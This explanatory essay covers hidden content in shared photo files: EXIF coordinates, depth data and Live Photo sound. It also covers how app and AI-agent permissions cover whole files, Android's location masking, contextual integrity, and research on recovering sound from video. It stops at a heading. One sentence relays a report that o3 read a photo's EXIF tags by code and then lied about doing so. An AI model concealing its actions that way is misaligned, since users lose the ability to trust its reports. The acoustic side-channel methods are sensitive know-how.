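# Hidden content in shared files and the permissions of multimodal AI agents

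## What a file contains and what a permission covers

A digital file usually holds more than a person sees when they open it. Cameras write the time and often the place into photographs, word processors can keep deleted text, and spreadsheets can contain hidden rows. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone, can often read this material as easily as what appears on the screen. They can also work out facts that the file does not store. A person who gives an agent a photo normally means to share the picture, but the agent's permission normally covers the whole file.

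A phone photo's file contains the picture, stored as a grid of pixels, and a block of data in a standard format called EXIF. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari, 2025) describes how cameras add this block automatically. It can hold the date and time, the camera's make, model and serial number, the lens settings and GPS coordinates. None of this appears in the picture, so users rarely notice it. The block can also include a thumbnail, a tiny copy of the image for quick previews. If an editing program crops the main picture but doesn't update the thumbnail, the thumbnail still shows what was cropped out.

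Many phones also record depth data, an estimate of how far away each part of the scene is, and many save a second or two of video with sound around the moment of the shot. Apple's 2023 notice *Photos & Privacy* lists depth and location among the things an app gets along with a photo, and the short video and edit history among the things a user can hold back when sharing one. So the parent who thinks of the file as one picture may also be sharing a home address, a timestamp, a bit of kitchen conversation and a record of the edits.

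A shared file can reveal visible, embedded and inferred content. Visible content is what the ordinary view of the file shows, such as the cake, children and wallpaper in a photo of a child's birthday party. Embedded content is stored in or with the file but absent from that view, such as location coordinates or sound. Inferred content is not in the file as such, but someone can deduce it, for example the child's age from the candles or the town from the view through the window. The boundaries are not always clear. A number plate in the background may be legible only after zooming in, and a face is visible but the person's name is inferred. The distinction matters in practice because a program can delete embedded content without changing the picture, but preventing an inference requires changing the picture.

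### Three ways for an agent to receive the photo

A multimodal agent interprets several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video, and uses tools to act for a user. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGAIA*, built one that does not take in a long recording whole. It requests a stretch of video between two times, a stretch of audio, or a cropped region of an image, and it can also search the web, open pages and run code. They describe its work as a series of steps, each with a thought *s*, an action *a* and an observation *o* that a tool returns. The model chooses each step with probability

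`p(s_t, a_t | x, s_<t, a_<t, o_<t)`

where *x* is the user's instruction together with the media, and the terms marked `<t` are everything from earlier steps. Two consequences follow for the birthday photo. The agent decides as it goes which parts to read, so nobody has a complete list beforehand. And whatever it reads stays available to every later step: coordinates from step two can end up in a web search at step nine.

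How much of the file a model can read depends on how the photo arrives. The most familiar way is to drop it into a chat, where the service converts the picture into a form the model accepts and doesn't pass on the rest of the file. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata" from images. OpenAI's models process neither metadata nor original file names, according to the company's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* and, for developers, *Images and vision*.

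The image may also be scaled down, by very different amounts. Anthropic's published limits for its newer models reduce a common 12-megapixel phone photo from 4,032 pixels wide to about 2,200. OpenAI's default setting for GPT-5.5 keeps roughly nine-tenths of the same photo's width, which leaves much of the small background detail legible.

These statements are about the model, and Anthropic can receive more of a file than the model does. A developer who sends Claude a photo as encoded data sends the entire file to Anthropic's servers, including any location coordinates the developer hasn't removed.

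An agent can also open the original file with software. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes an isolated computing environment, called a container, in which Claude runs Python on files that a developer has uploaded. Anthropic stores those files "as-is", including any signed record of origin they already carry. The container includes Pillow, an image library that can read EXIF data. Anthropic does not mention EXIF in that guide, but a file that keeps its other metadata should keep its EXIF block too. With a few words of code, the developer chooses whether to pass an uploaded image to the model as a picture or place it in the container as a file, as Anthropic documents for its file-storage service.

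Users of a consumer app may not know whether the model is only viewing an image or also opening the file with code. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked OpenAI's o3, in ChatGPT, where a photo was taken. *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes how the model viewed the photo and then ran Python code that reported its full size, 3,456 by 4,608 pixels, and cropped the area around a number plate for a closer look. Two days later Willison (2025) reported a test by Sam Patterson, who had put false GPS coordinates into some photos. When Patterson reminded o3 that it could read those tags with Python, it did so and identified a mismatch between coordinates in suburban Bangkok and an Andean landscape. The tags had evidently reached the code environment. That is compatible with OpenAI's statement that the model does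 not process metadata, if the statement covers only the image input and not the copy that the code opens. A user could easily take it to cover both. Willison says Claude's consumer app has a comparable server-side environment.

The remaining way to get a file is through an interface that an operating system or cloud service offers to other software, and what the interface passes on varies by product. Apple's photo picker, the panel in which an iPhone user selects pictures for an app, passes on all image metadata by default, according to *Embed the Photos picker in your app*, WWDC Notes' summary of an Apple developer session. Since iOS 17, released in 2023, users have been able to remove the location through an options menu. An Apple engineer points to the same menu (Keerthi, 2023) in a reply to *Uploading photos on iOS strips Exif GPS location data*, a bug report that treated the removal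 of coordinates as a fault.

Google's services differ in the photo data they make available to apps. Under Google's *Access app-created media items*, an app connected to Google Photos can get the time, the camera model and the exposure settings, and can download the image with all its EXIF data except the location. It can fetch the video part of a motion photo separately. Google Drive's data format includes location, and Google's *Class* page for image locations lists fields for latitude, longitude and altitude. Drive also supplies information that was never in the photo, such as the file's owners and the last person to modify it, which appear in Google's *REST Resource* page for files.

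| Part of the photo | Image in a chat | Original file opened with code | Operating-system or cloud interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Yes, often smaller | Yes, at full size | Yes |
| Time and camera data | No | Yes | Yes with Apple's picker (by default) and Google Photos |
| Coordinates | No | Yes, unless the phone or browser removed them on upload | Apple's picker: yes, unless the user removes them. Google Photos: no. Google Drive: yes |
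| EXIF thumbnail | No | Yes | Undocumented |
| Depth data | No | If the uploaded copy has it | Yes, with Apple's photo access |
| Short video with sound | No | If the uploaded copy has it | Google Photos: separate download. Apple: the user can leave it out when sharing |
| Edit history | No | If the uploaded copy has it | Apple: the user can leave it out when sharing |

### Grants for containers

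A grant is what a user has allowed software to read or do, whether through a setting, a prompt, the choice of a file or a written or spoken instruction. Most grants cover a container, such as a file, a folder, a photo library or an account. An iPhone user can give an app either the full photo library or only selected photos through the picker, which, as Apple's *Meet the new Photos picker* explains, means the app doesn't need access to the full library. iOS 17 made the request for the full library more informative. According to 9to5Mac, it gives the number of photos and videos and reminds people that the app may see location data and captions. The user is still deciding whether to share the library as a whole.

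There are decent reasons for permissions to cover whole files. An operating system can check a request when a program opens a file, but once the program has the bytes, the system has little control over which of them it uses. To grant access by kind of information, the system would have to parse every format and keep up as manufacturers add new fields. People also find it easier to select a photo than to answer seven questions about it. And inferred content isn't stored at any particular place in the file, so the system can't block access to it separately.

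The difficulty is easy to overstate, though. Apple's options menu and Google Photos' removal of coordinates both control a kind of information inside a file, and they work because the field is well known and easy to find. But neither control depends on the task. Apple's menu offers the same choice whether the app is used to print the photo or put it on a map.

Least privilege is the principle that software should get only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out for computer systems in 1975. An agent needs only a smaller version of a photo to caption it, and only its timestamp to sort it by date. Permission to read the whole file gives too much access in both cases, even though a single file is the smallest unit available. The principle is harder to apply to agents because they work out what they need partway through a task.

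An agent's permission also needs written limits. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting in Valencia where thirty experts discussed the risks of such systems. They concluded that organisations cannot meaningfully measure compliance without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do. A permission that specifies only "this file" gives an auditor very little to measure against.

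A side channel is a route to protected information that avoids the permission meant to guard it. Scope creep is access or use beyond what the user meant to grant, even where the technical permission covers it. The same act can be both, as when an app that lacks permission to use a phone's location reads coordinates from the photo library. The app bypasses the location permission, and its photo permission covers the access even though the user didn't mean to share location data.

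Nguyen and colleagues treat Android's shared storage as a side channel of this sort, because one app can read what the camera app has written there. They monitored the outgoing traffic of 5,000 popular apps while testers shared images, and found that 1,095 sent at least one sensitive type of metadata. Microsoft's OneDrive sent five: date and time, phone model, brand, serial number and GPS position. Nguyen and colleagues count all of this as leakage. That seems hasty for a storage service, since a person who backs up family photos probably wants to keep the dates and places, and so the traffic alone isn't enough to determine whether the app did something wrong.

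### Contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, offers a way to settle what a permission covers. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy or control. Five parameters describe a flow, and changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

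Suppose the parent sends the birthday photo to an agent and asks for a caption. The *sender* is the parent, and the *recipient* is the agent, along with the company that runs it. The *subject* is whoever the information is about, here the child, the guests, and an aunt whose voice is in the two seconds of sound. The picture, the coordinates, and the speech are each a separate *information type*. The *transmission principle* is the condition under which the information moves, which here is that it be used only to write a caption.

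A container grant specifies the sender and, loosely, the recipient, but not the subject, the information type or the transmission principle. Even the recipient can be broader than it looks. Anthropic warns that files a developer uploads to Claude's file storage are open to the developer's entire workspace, not just to one end user or conversation. In the OneDrive case, the theory gives a reasonable answer: the same coordinates, sent by the same parent to the same company, are appropriate for a private backup but inappropriate for an advertising profile.

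The theory is hard to apply to agents because it judges a flow by established norms, and people have had little time to establish any for software that reads a file, reasons about it and acts. Nissenbaum's method is to compare the new practice with the older one it replaces, and then to ask whether the change serves the purposes of the setting, but people can still disagree about the answer. Norms can also differ from intentions. If the parent fully intends the agent to transcribe the sound, there is no scope creep against the parent's grant, but the aunt may still have a fair complaint.

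### Reading, inferring and passing on

An agent with the birthday photo can go wrong by reading more than the parent meant it to, for example by running code to print the GPS tags when asked for a caption. Willison's post relays a second-hand report that o3, during a location-guessing game, used a software package to read EXIF tags and then lied about it, although the step was visible in its reasoning. Removing the coordinates before the agent gets the file, or giving it the picture alone, is a fairly direct remedy for excess reading.

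That remedy does not stop an agent from inferring more than the parent intended. Willison removed the metadata from other photos by taking screenshots of them, and o3 still gave convincing locations for scenes in rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires. He had asked for a location, so the inference was within what he had permitted. If he had asked only for a caption, the same inference would have gone beyond that, but no file permission could have prevented it, because the agent needs the pixels to write the caption. Any limit has to apply to what the agent concludes, keeps or reports.

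Finally, the agent can leak information it was allowed to read. If the parent asks it to sort a year of photos by place, it needs the coordinates, but it should not put those of the family home into a web search or leave them in an album it publishes. Restricting what the agent reads cannot prevent this, because the task requires the coordinates, so the check has to happen where data leaves. Claude's code container, for instance, has no internet access, so code running there cannot send the coordinates anywhere itself. But the code's output returns to the model, and Anthropic lets developers give the same model a web search tool.

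## Phone apps that read location from photos

Phone apps were reading more from photos than users meant to share well before AI agents could. The best-documented case involves the Android app of Shutterfly, a company that prints and stores photos. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) observed the app sending precise coordinates to Shutterfly's server, although the app had no permission to use the phone's location. It read the coordinates from the EXIF data of images in the photo library and sent them in fields labelled "latitude" and "longitude".

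### Coordinates in a photo file

EXIF data consists of numbered fields grouped into directories. In the copy of Android's source code at code.yawk.at, field 0x8825 of the main directory points to a separate GPS directory. That directory stores latitude and longitude each as three fractions, for degrees, minutes and seconds, with a letter for the hemisphere.

Android's developers test their software on a photo taken with a Google Pixel phone in July 2017. Its latitude is 33/1, 59/1, 4530/100 N and its longitude is 118/1, 28/1, 3124/100 W, according to a code change by Mancini, in *Add support for simpler Lat/Long values*. A minute is a sixtieth of a degree and a second is a sixtieth of a minute, so in decimal degrees:

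`latitude = 33 + 59/60 + 45.30/3600 = 33.99592`

`longitude = −(118 + 28/60 + 31.24/3600) = −118.47534`

The minus sign means west, and the point is in the Venice district of Los Angeles. A hundredth of a second of latitude is about 30 centimetres, finer than a phone's GPS can measure, so the format loses no detail that would help someone find a particular house.

### How the researchers found it

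Reardon and colleagues looked for protected information leaving the phone and then worked backwards to find out how the app had obtained it, rather than searching specifically for apps that read EXIF data. They collected 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps from the US Google Play store and ran them on about a dozen phones with a modified version of Android 6 that logged what each app accessed.

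Before each run, the researchers recorded the values that Android's permissions were supposed to protect, such as the phone's coordinates and its IMEI, a number that identifies the handset. A program called the Monkey then tapped and swiped at random in the app for ten minutes while a monitor inspected the network traffic. The monitor could decrypt most encrypted traffic because the researchers had installed their own security certificate on the phone. It searched for the recorded values in plain text and in common encodings. Some apps disguised data in less common ways, such as encoding it and then reversing the text. Whenever the researchers worked out a new disguise, they added it to their decoder and searched all the traffic again.

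The researchers then looked for data that each app had sent but had no permission to read. They grouped these suspect cases by data type and destination, because cases that matched on both usually came from the same code. They manually reverse-engineered one app from each group to find out how it had obtained the data. Finally, they searched the whole collection for distinctive text from the code responsible, to see which other apps contained it.

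Seventy apps sent location data without a location permission. When the team reverse-engineered them, it found that most had received the data from advertising services, which had apparently estimated it from the phone's internet address. The estimates were less precise when the team repeated the test in another place. Only Shutterfly's app had a real side channel to GPS coordinates.

| Protected data | Apps seen sending it without permission | Apps containing the code |
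|---|---|---|
| IMEI | 13 | 159 |
| Phone's network hardware address | 42 | 12,408 |
| Wi-Fi router's hardware address, which can reveal location | 5 | 355 |
| GPS coordinates | 1 | 1 |

Finding the code in an app is much weaker evidence than seeing the app send the data. Of the 12,408 apps in the second row, all but 748 had permission to read the address anyway. The other 748 could have bypassed the permission, but the researchers saw only 42 do it. A blog summary with the same title as the paper, *50 ways to leak your data* (2019), nevertheless reported that all 748 were gathering and sending the address. The figure of 1,325 apps reported in the press is in neither of the paper's tables of results. The researchers saw at most 61 apps send protected data, or fewer if some appear in more than one row.

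The true number could still be higher, because the Monkey can't get past a login screen and some apps won't connect when they detect an unfamiliar certificate. The method also requires researchers to know exactly what to search for. It would catch an AI agent that sent the coordinates above, but probably not one that looked at the photo and wrote "near Venice Beach".

### What Shutterfly's users had allowed

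Shutterfly did not dispute that its app handled the coordinates. The company replied that if users let their images carry location data, that data comes with the photos they upload, or with photos the app reads on the phone "with their express permission". Naked Security's *Rogue Android apps ignore your permissions* reports this reply and adds that Shutterfly considered the use consistent with Android's developer agreement.

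The reply assumes that permission to read a file covers everything in it. At the time, an Android app with the storage permission could indeed read the whole image file. A photo service also has legitimate uses for location, such as grouping holiday pictures by place. Reardon and colleagues accept that Shutterfly may not have meant to get around the location permission and may never have used the data.

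The researchers' evidence against OpenX, an advertising company, is much more damaging than their evidence against Shutterfly. Code that OpenX supplied to other apps first requested the Wi-Fi router's address through Android's official route. If Android refused, the code took the address from an unprotected system file. The researchers report nothing like this for Shutterfly. Its app lacked a location permission, but they don't report that a user had refused it one.

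Permission to read photos can also be understood as covering only one kind of information. Android had a separate permission for location, so someone who let an app read their photos could reasonably think it still wasn't allowed to read their location. Leaving location tagging on lets the camera store the location, but doesn't determine who else may read it.

A photo library can reveal more than the location permission would. That permission lets an app find out where the phone is after the user grants it, but the library may hold years of dated locations from before the app was installed. CommonsWare's *EXIF Metadata Redaction*, a chapter of a handbook for Android developers, points out that a photo taken five minutes ago shows roughly where the phone is now, and that many older photos from one area suggest where the owner lives.

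Shutterfly's defence is fairly good for photos that users chose to upload, for the same reason as with OneDrive's backups. It is weaker for photos that the app only read on the phone. Users had expressly allowed the app to access those as photos, and the company stretched that permission to cover a record of where they had been.

### Android's repair

Google paid Reardon and colleagues a bounty for their findings and promised to address many of them in Android 10, which it released in September 2019. The researchers objected that this left out everyone whose phone could not run the new version.

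Android 10 introduced a separate permission, ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION, for reading the location stored in media files. According to Google's developer guide *Access media files from shared storage*, the system hides photo coordinates by default from apps that use its newer storage rules. To read the coordinates, an app must hold this permission and request the original version of the photo by calling setRequireOriginal().

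The system does this without changing the photo. Android hides the bytes that contain the location whenever an app without the permission reads the file, according to Sharkey's *Redact location Exif tags when no permission*, the code change that introduced the masking. Apps can still see the coordinates in photos they created. The command for requesting originals is mainly for backup apps, which need exact copies. If the app lacks the permission, the request fails, so the app doesn't unknowingly save an incomplete copy.

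Android uses fixed lists of EXIF fields and media-file sections to determine what to mask, as shown in the code for *Redact ISOBMFF boxes with 'free'* (Android Open Source Project). Photos and videos can also carry a second copy of the location in XMP, another metadata format. Google's tests for video files check that Android hides that copy too (Hansson, 2020, *Split location redaction test*).

Android's media-location permission does not necessarily give users a separate choice about sharing the location stored in their photos. Apps must request the permission while running, but Android groups it with access to photos, so a user who allows an app to read photos may never be asked separately about location.

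The masking also had gaps. CommonsWare found that on Android 10 an app could still get coordinates by opening a file directly or through the system's document picker, the panel for choosing any kind of file. Google's documents seem to conflict on video. According to the developer guide, apps need no additional permission to read a video's location, but Hansson's tests check that Android hides it. The guide may be out of date.

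Nguyen and colleagues, whose survey of mobile privacy supplied the OneDrive example, wrote in 2025 that Android has no permission to protect EXIF data. In fact, it has had one for photo coordinates since version 10, although it leaves gaps. The claim is correct for the other fields they list, including the date and time and the phone's make, model and serial number. Android's searchable index of photos also treats coordinates differently from other data. According to Android Developers' *android.provider.MediaStore.Images.ImageColumns*, the latitude entry has been empty since Android 10 for privacy reasons, but apps can still look up a photo's description and exposure time.

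The survey's figures suggest that coordinates have some protection. Of the 5,000 apps that Nguyen and colleagues tested, 1,055 sent the phone model and 1,043 the date and time, but only 680 sent GPS data. Some of the 680 may have held the media-location permission or used a route that Android doesn't mask, but the traffic counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Photo pickers

Google went further with the photo picker it introduced in Android 13 in 2022. An app that uses the picker gets only the photos the user selects, and the picker removed the coordinates from those photos even if the app had the media-location permission. A developer named Tobias found that his app could read when a photo was taken but not where, although it had both photo access and the media-location permission. Others complained on the Google Issue Tracker that the picker ignored a permission that existed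 for this purpose.

People use iNaturalist to record sightings of plants and animals, and a sighting is far less useful without a location. In a forum thread, *Android app not reading picture location data*, one of the app's developers suggested either sharing the photo from the phone's gallery or opening the picker's menu and choosing "Browse". With both methods, the app received the coordinates. A person could therefore share the same photo with the app but give it different information depending on which menu they used.

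Sharing a photo from another app can also remove its location. Lund (2025), in *ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission required to prevent stripping exif data when transferring files*, reported that Android removed GPS data from photos sent to another device if the sending app lacked the media-location permission.

Google said in 2022 that it would consider letting users include a photo's location, according to Android Authority's *Google is working to add more granular privacy controls to Android's Photo Picker* (2026). The option arrived in August 2026. When an app requests location, Android's photo picker now displays the question "Include location info?" Android saves the answer for that app, and the user can change it with a button in the picker, according to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026). At the end of August, Android Authority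 reported that the photo editor Snapseed was the first app to support the option.

Apple's picker starts from the opposite default and includes the coordinates unless the user removes them.

| How the app gets the photo | Coordinates | Date and time |
|---|---|---|
| Android photo library | Hidden unless the app has the media-location permission | Yes |
| Android photo picker | Removed unless the user agrees to include them | Yes |
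| Android document picker | Included in tests on Android 10 | Yes |
| iPhone photo picker | Included unless the user removes them | Yes |

### Choosing a photo as permission

Photo pickers are an example of user-driven access control, which Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012. In their design, the operating system supplies a button or panel that an app can place on its own screen. When the user acts through it, such as by taking a picture, that action also grants the access it requires, without a separate permission prompt. The system must prevent the app from disguising the button or pressing it itself, since otherwise a click would be poor evidence of what the user wanted.

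Android's picker fits this description closely. In a 2025 post on the Android Developers Blog, Google promotes it as a way to eliminate permission requests during use. A newer version appears inside the app's own screen, but the system draws it and the app can't cover or alter it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Android introduces Embedded Photo Picker for in-app media selection*. The app gets access only to the items the user picks.

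Letting users select individual pictures is better than giving an app the whole library. Shutterfly's app could have received only the twelve pictures someone wanted printed, and no record of where that person had been on other days. A selection also gives the system much more information about what the user wants than a general permission granted months earlier.

But tapping on a photo only shows that the user wants to share the photo, not whether they want to share its coordinates, so any default will be wrong for somebody. Shutterfly's users may have given away locations they never thought about, while iNaturalist's users lost locations they wanted to send. With its new question, Google in effect admits that choosing a photo doesn't settle the matter, and returns to the kind of prompt that the picker was meant to replace.

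The permission prompt covers only location. The app still receives the date, camera model and serial number without a prompt, and software may be able to infer the location from the picture even after the coordinates are removed.

Remembering the answer for each app makes sense for a photo editor, which does much the same job every time, but is riskier for an AI assistant, whose tasks vary. If someone includes location so that the assistant can sort their holiday photos and then forgets to change the setting, they will also send it the coordinates of their home when they later ask for a caption for a birthday picture taken there.

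## Sound recorded with or recovered from still photos

Android's photo picker now prompts users about location, but a phone photo can also contain sound. Apple calls such pictures Live Photos, and the Android format is called Motion Photo. According to Apple's *Take and edit Live Photos*, an iPhone records the 1.5 seconds before and after the user takes the picture, and the feature is on by default. If a user turns it off in the Camera app, it later turns back on unless the user also changes a setting to preserve the choice. The three seconds recorded are enough for seven or eight words at an ordinary speaking pace.

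Researchers have also recovered sound from silent video, and some press reports have stretched their results into a claim about ordinary photos.

### How the two formats store sound

A Live Photo consists of two files, a still and a short video, with a shared identifier that lets software match them. Apple's photo library treats the pair as one item with several parts, called resources. An app with access to the library can list an item's resources, and the video appears as a separate entry, which Apple's *PHAssetResourceType.pairedVideo* defines as the original video component.

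An edited Live Photo may still contain its earlier version. According to documentation that an Apple engineer quotes in the forum thread *PHAssetResource deprecated originalFilename replaced with filename*, an edited item has resources for its content both before and after the edit. Apple also lists the original and current paired videos as separate resource types. So if someone removes the sound in an edit, an app with library access can probably still get the original sound.

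A Motion Photo is a single file. Android Developers' *Motion Photo Format* specifies a still image, often a JPEG, with a complete video file attached to the end. The video may include one sound track. A directory in the still's XMP metadata lists the parts in order and gives the length of each added part, so software can calculate where the video begins:

`start of video = length of still + padding + lengths of any parts in between`

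The blog post *extracting video from motion photos on linux* (2025) shows this directory for a real photo, as read by the program exiftool. The still takes up 2,570,425 bytes with no padding, and a brightness layer called a gain map takes up another 46,353. The video therefore starts after byte 2,616,778. It is 2,106,347 bytes long, or about 45% of the file.

A viewer may not show that a Motion Photo has video and sound attached. If the metadata flag that marks the file as a Motion Photo is set to zero, software must treat the file as an ordinary still "even if a video is in fact appended to the file". Software may also ignore the video if the file's name doesn't follow the expected pattern, so a person could rename a photo, see only a still picture when they open it, and share it with the sound still attached.

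### Photo access without microphone access

An Android app needs the RECORD_AUDIO permission to capture sound, as Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Your Camera Can Hear You*. iPhones also have a separate microphone permission. Neither permission protects sound that the camera app has already stored with a photo, because another app can read that sound as part of the photo library. A library of 5,000 three-second Live Photos taken over several years contains more than four hours of sound. Most of it is surely of little interest, but the owner may never have thought of the library as a collection of recordings.

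The mismatch resembles Shutterfly's use of photo coordinates, but Android's masking covers only location fields, so it doesn't remove a sound track.

Even a user who selects a single photo may give an app a video. The filter for images in Apple's picker includes Live Photos, and Apple tells developers that the system offers an app several representations of the selected item. After the same tap, the app can request just the still, or it can request the Live Photo and extract the video.

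On Android, any interface that passes on a Motion Photo file unchanged also passes on its sound. The Android Developers format documentation does not specify whether the photo picker removes the video.

iPhone users sharing from the Photos app can tap a button marked LIVE to send only the still image of a Live Photo. Apple's *Share photos and videos on iPhone* describes the other options, including a separate switch for location, so someone who turns off location may send the sound anyway.

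| How the user shares a Live Photo | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| To a service that supports Live Photos, with the LIVE button on | Still and video with sound |
| With the LIVE button off | Still |
| By Mail | Still |
| To a device or service that doesn't support Live Photos | Still |
| By AirDrop or iCloud link, with "All Photos Data" on | Original file, edit history and metadata |

### One Live Photo and two agents

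Suppose the birthday picture is a Live Photo, and its audio includes the aunt mentioning a hospital appointment just before the parent took the picture. The parent uploads it to a chat and asks for a caption. The service passes only the still to the model, so the agent can't find out what the aunt said, whatever tools it has.

Another parent gives the same task to an agent on their computer, working in a folder of exported originals. The agent finds the still and the video side by side. It can extract the sound track with a media tool and run it through speech recognition, or process it directly if the model accepts audio. The caption might then mention the appointment.

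Apple's use of separate files for the still and the video provides some accidental protection. If the parent uploads only the still to an agent's code environment, the agent does not receive the video. A Motion Photo stores the video at the end of the JPEG itself, so an agent that receives the original file to check its date also receives the sound, and a few lines of code can extract the video.

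A caption doesn't require sound, though sound would be useful if the parent wanted to find the photo in which everyone was singing.

People can already do all of this with ordinary tools, but none of the works cited here documents an agent using a photo's stored sound when its user meant to share only the picture. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because extracting the sound doesn't alter the photo and users may never check which commands an agent ran.

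### The visual microphone

Deleting the sound track doesn't always remove every trace of the sound. In *The Visual Microphone* (2014), Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues recovered speech from silent high-speed video of ordinary objects. Sound makes a light object such as a bag of potato chips vibrate, typically by about a tenth of a micrometre. According to MIT News' *Extracting audio from visual information*, that movement can be five thousandths of a pixel in a close-up, but it still slightly changes the colour of pixels along an edge.

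The researchers' software separates each frame into patterns of different sizes and orientations. It then measures each pattern's phase, which shifts roughly in proportion to small movements, and compares it with the phase in a reference frame:

`Φ(r, θ, t) = Σ A(r, θ, x, y)² × [φ(r, θ, x, y, t) − φ(r, θ, x, y, t₀)]`

Here *r* is the size of the pattern, *θ* its orientation, *φ* its phase at point (*x*, *y*), and *t₀* the time of the reference frame. *A* is the strength of the texture, so clear edges get more weight than blank areas. The software aligns the results for all sizes and orientations, adds them together and filters out noise to approximate the sound wave.

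Most of the experiments used bright lamps, loud sound of 80 to 110 decibels, and a camera 0.5 to 2 metres away that took at least 2,000 frames a second. In the best-known demonstration, which was more difficult, the researchers filmed a chip bag through soundproof glass, in natural light and from 15 feet away, and recovered comprehensible speech from a person near the bag. In a comparison using six recorded sentences, the method scored 0.59 to 0.77 on an intelligibility scale from 0 to 1. A laser instrument scored 0.68 to 0.76 but needed reflective tape on the bag. A brick used as a control gave almost no signal.

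In general, the camera has to take more frames per second than the sound has vibrations per second. Davis and colleagues therefore doubt that old silent films contain enough information. Many modern cameras can partly get around this limit because they have a rolling shutter, which captures each row of the image at a slightly different moment. With an ordinary camera recording at 60 frames a second, the researchers obtained about 62,000 samples a second, although 30% were missing. They filmed a candy bag near a loudspeaker playing a reading of "The Raven". The recovered sound was less clear than with the high-speed camera, but MIT News reported that such sound might still reveal a speaker's gender or the number of people in a room.

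Later methods mostly use more specialised equipment. *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) describes work with laser patterns, paired cameras and event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. *Event2Audio* (2025) reports real-time recovery of speech from a loudspeaker's moving membrane, with an intelligibility score of 0.67.

### Side Eye

Long, Naghavi and colleagues (2023), in *Side Eye*, showed that a phone's camera can pick up sound even when it films only a ceiling. Phone lenses hang on small springs so that the camera can focus and steady the picture. When a loudspeaker plays on the same table as the phone, vibrations travel through the table and shake the lens. The picture shifts very slightly, and the rolling shutter captures the shift row by row. The researchers considered a hypothetical malicious app with permission to use the camera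 but not the microphone.

The researchers played 10,000 recordings of single digits, spoken by 20 people, through a loudspeaker beside a phone on a glass desk. The volume was 85 decibels, comparable to shouting. They trained an AI model on most of the resulting videos and tested it on the others. On videos from a Google Pixel 3, the model identified the digit 80.66% of the time, the speaker 91.28% of the time and the speaker's gender 99.67% of the time. Across ten phones from Google, Samsung and Apple, accuracy on digits ranged from 57% to 81%. The paper's text gives the minimum as 61%, but its results include 57% for a Samsung S8+.

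This was a fairly easy test for the model, which had only ten words to choose from and had trained on the same voices, phone and desk. Accuracy also fell sharply at lower volumes, as the results for a Pixel 2 show:

| Loudspeaker volume | Correct digit | Correct speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 85 decibels (shouting) | 80% | 91% |
| 65 decibels (normal conversation) | 68% | 76% |
| 55 decibels (quiet conversation) | 28% | 35% |
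| 45 decibels (whisper) | 13% | 9% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 5% |

With the phone and loudspeaker in different rooms, the model identified only 15% of digits, even at 85 decibels. Commercial speech-to-text services from Google, IBM and Apple couldn't detect speech in the recovered signals. Live speech produced no discernible signal, whether the person speaking was holding the phone or sitting in front of it. The researchers think this is because soft body tissue transmits vibration poorly and sound travelling through the air is too weak to shake the phone enough.

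CyberInsider nevertheless reported that Side Eye could extract ambient sound from "the time an image was taken". The project's website, *Side Eye*, states that the attack needs a burst of photos, or a muted video, but it also adds to the confusion by warning about eavesdroppers with whom people share "photos". The researchers say phone cameras capture roughly 30,000 rows a second, so a frame with 1,080 rows covers about 36 milliseconds. That is much shorter than a spoken word, and a single picture provides no reference frame for measuring movement. Neither method can recover speech from an ordinary still photo.

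A Live Photo without its sound track is closer to what Long and colleagues studied, since it still includes a short silent video. But they got their best results from an app that used very short exposures and turned off stabilisation and autofocus, so a family photo taken with the normal camera app would be much harder to exploit.

A newer attack uses measurements of the phone's movement instead of the picture. Ji and colleagues found that many Android phones supply these measurements to apps while the camera is running, to help steady the image. On 26 of the 50 phones they tested, apps received more than 200 measurements a second, the default limit Android sets to prevent motion sensors from being used as microphones. On the six fastest phones, the researchers' software correctly recognised an average of 52% of words played through the phone's own loudspeaker. Switching off the microphone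 and camera in Android's privacy controls did not stop the measurements. Applying the 200-a-second limit to them reduced word accuracy to 2%, so phone makers could fix the problem fairly easily. The attack wouldn't work from a finished photo, because it requires an app that is running during a live camera session.

### Bystanders' voices

For an existing photo, sound stored with it is a more practical concern than sound recovered from the image, and it often includes the voices of people who gave no permission. The aunt didn't take the picture, choose the file or instruct the agent. Only the parent can turn off the LIVE button, and they may not realise that the file contains her voice. If she was standing behind the phone, nothing in the picture would suggest whose permission to ask for.

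People often accept that a microphone will pick them up when someone nearby is filming, but taking a Live Photo looks just like taking a still, so bystanders get little warning. The recording also includes sound from before the parent presses the button, when the aunt may not know that anyone is taking a picture. Still, a few seconds of party chatter will rarely harm anyone.

Few people would play thousands of Live Photos to find one person's remarks, but an agent could transcribe them all and group them by voice. Apple already uses audio classification on the device to help organise the photo library.

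Giving the agent only the still image keeps the aunt's recorded words out of the task, and nobody has to identify her or ask her permission. If the task needs sound, the parent's permission is not evidence that the aunt agreed. Her legal position is a separate question under data-protection law.

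## Location inferred from the picture itself

An agent may be able to work out where a picture was taken even if it receives only the still image, without sound or coordinates. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can estimate a location from the buildings, plants and signs in view. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that most people are unaware of this. The immediate risks it lists include covert surveillance, profiling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

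*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports tests of 25 models on four sets of images. Accuracy reached 61% on images resembling social media posts, but the models did poorly on generic street views. Privacy International therefore overstates their ability when it also says that they can locate "any given photo" with striking accuracy.

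### How a model narrows down a place

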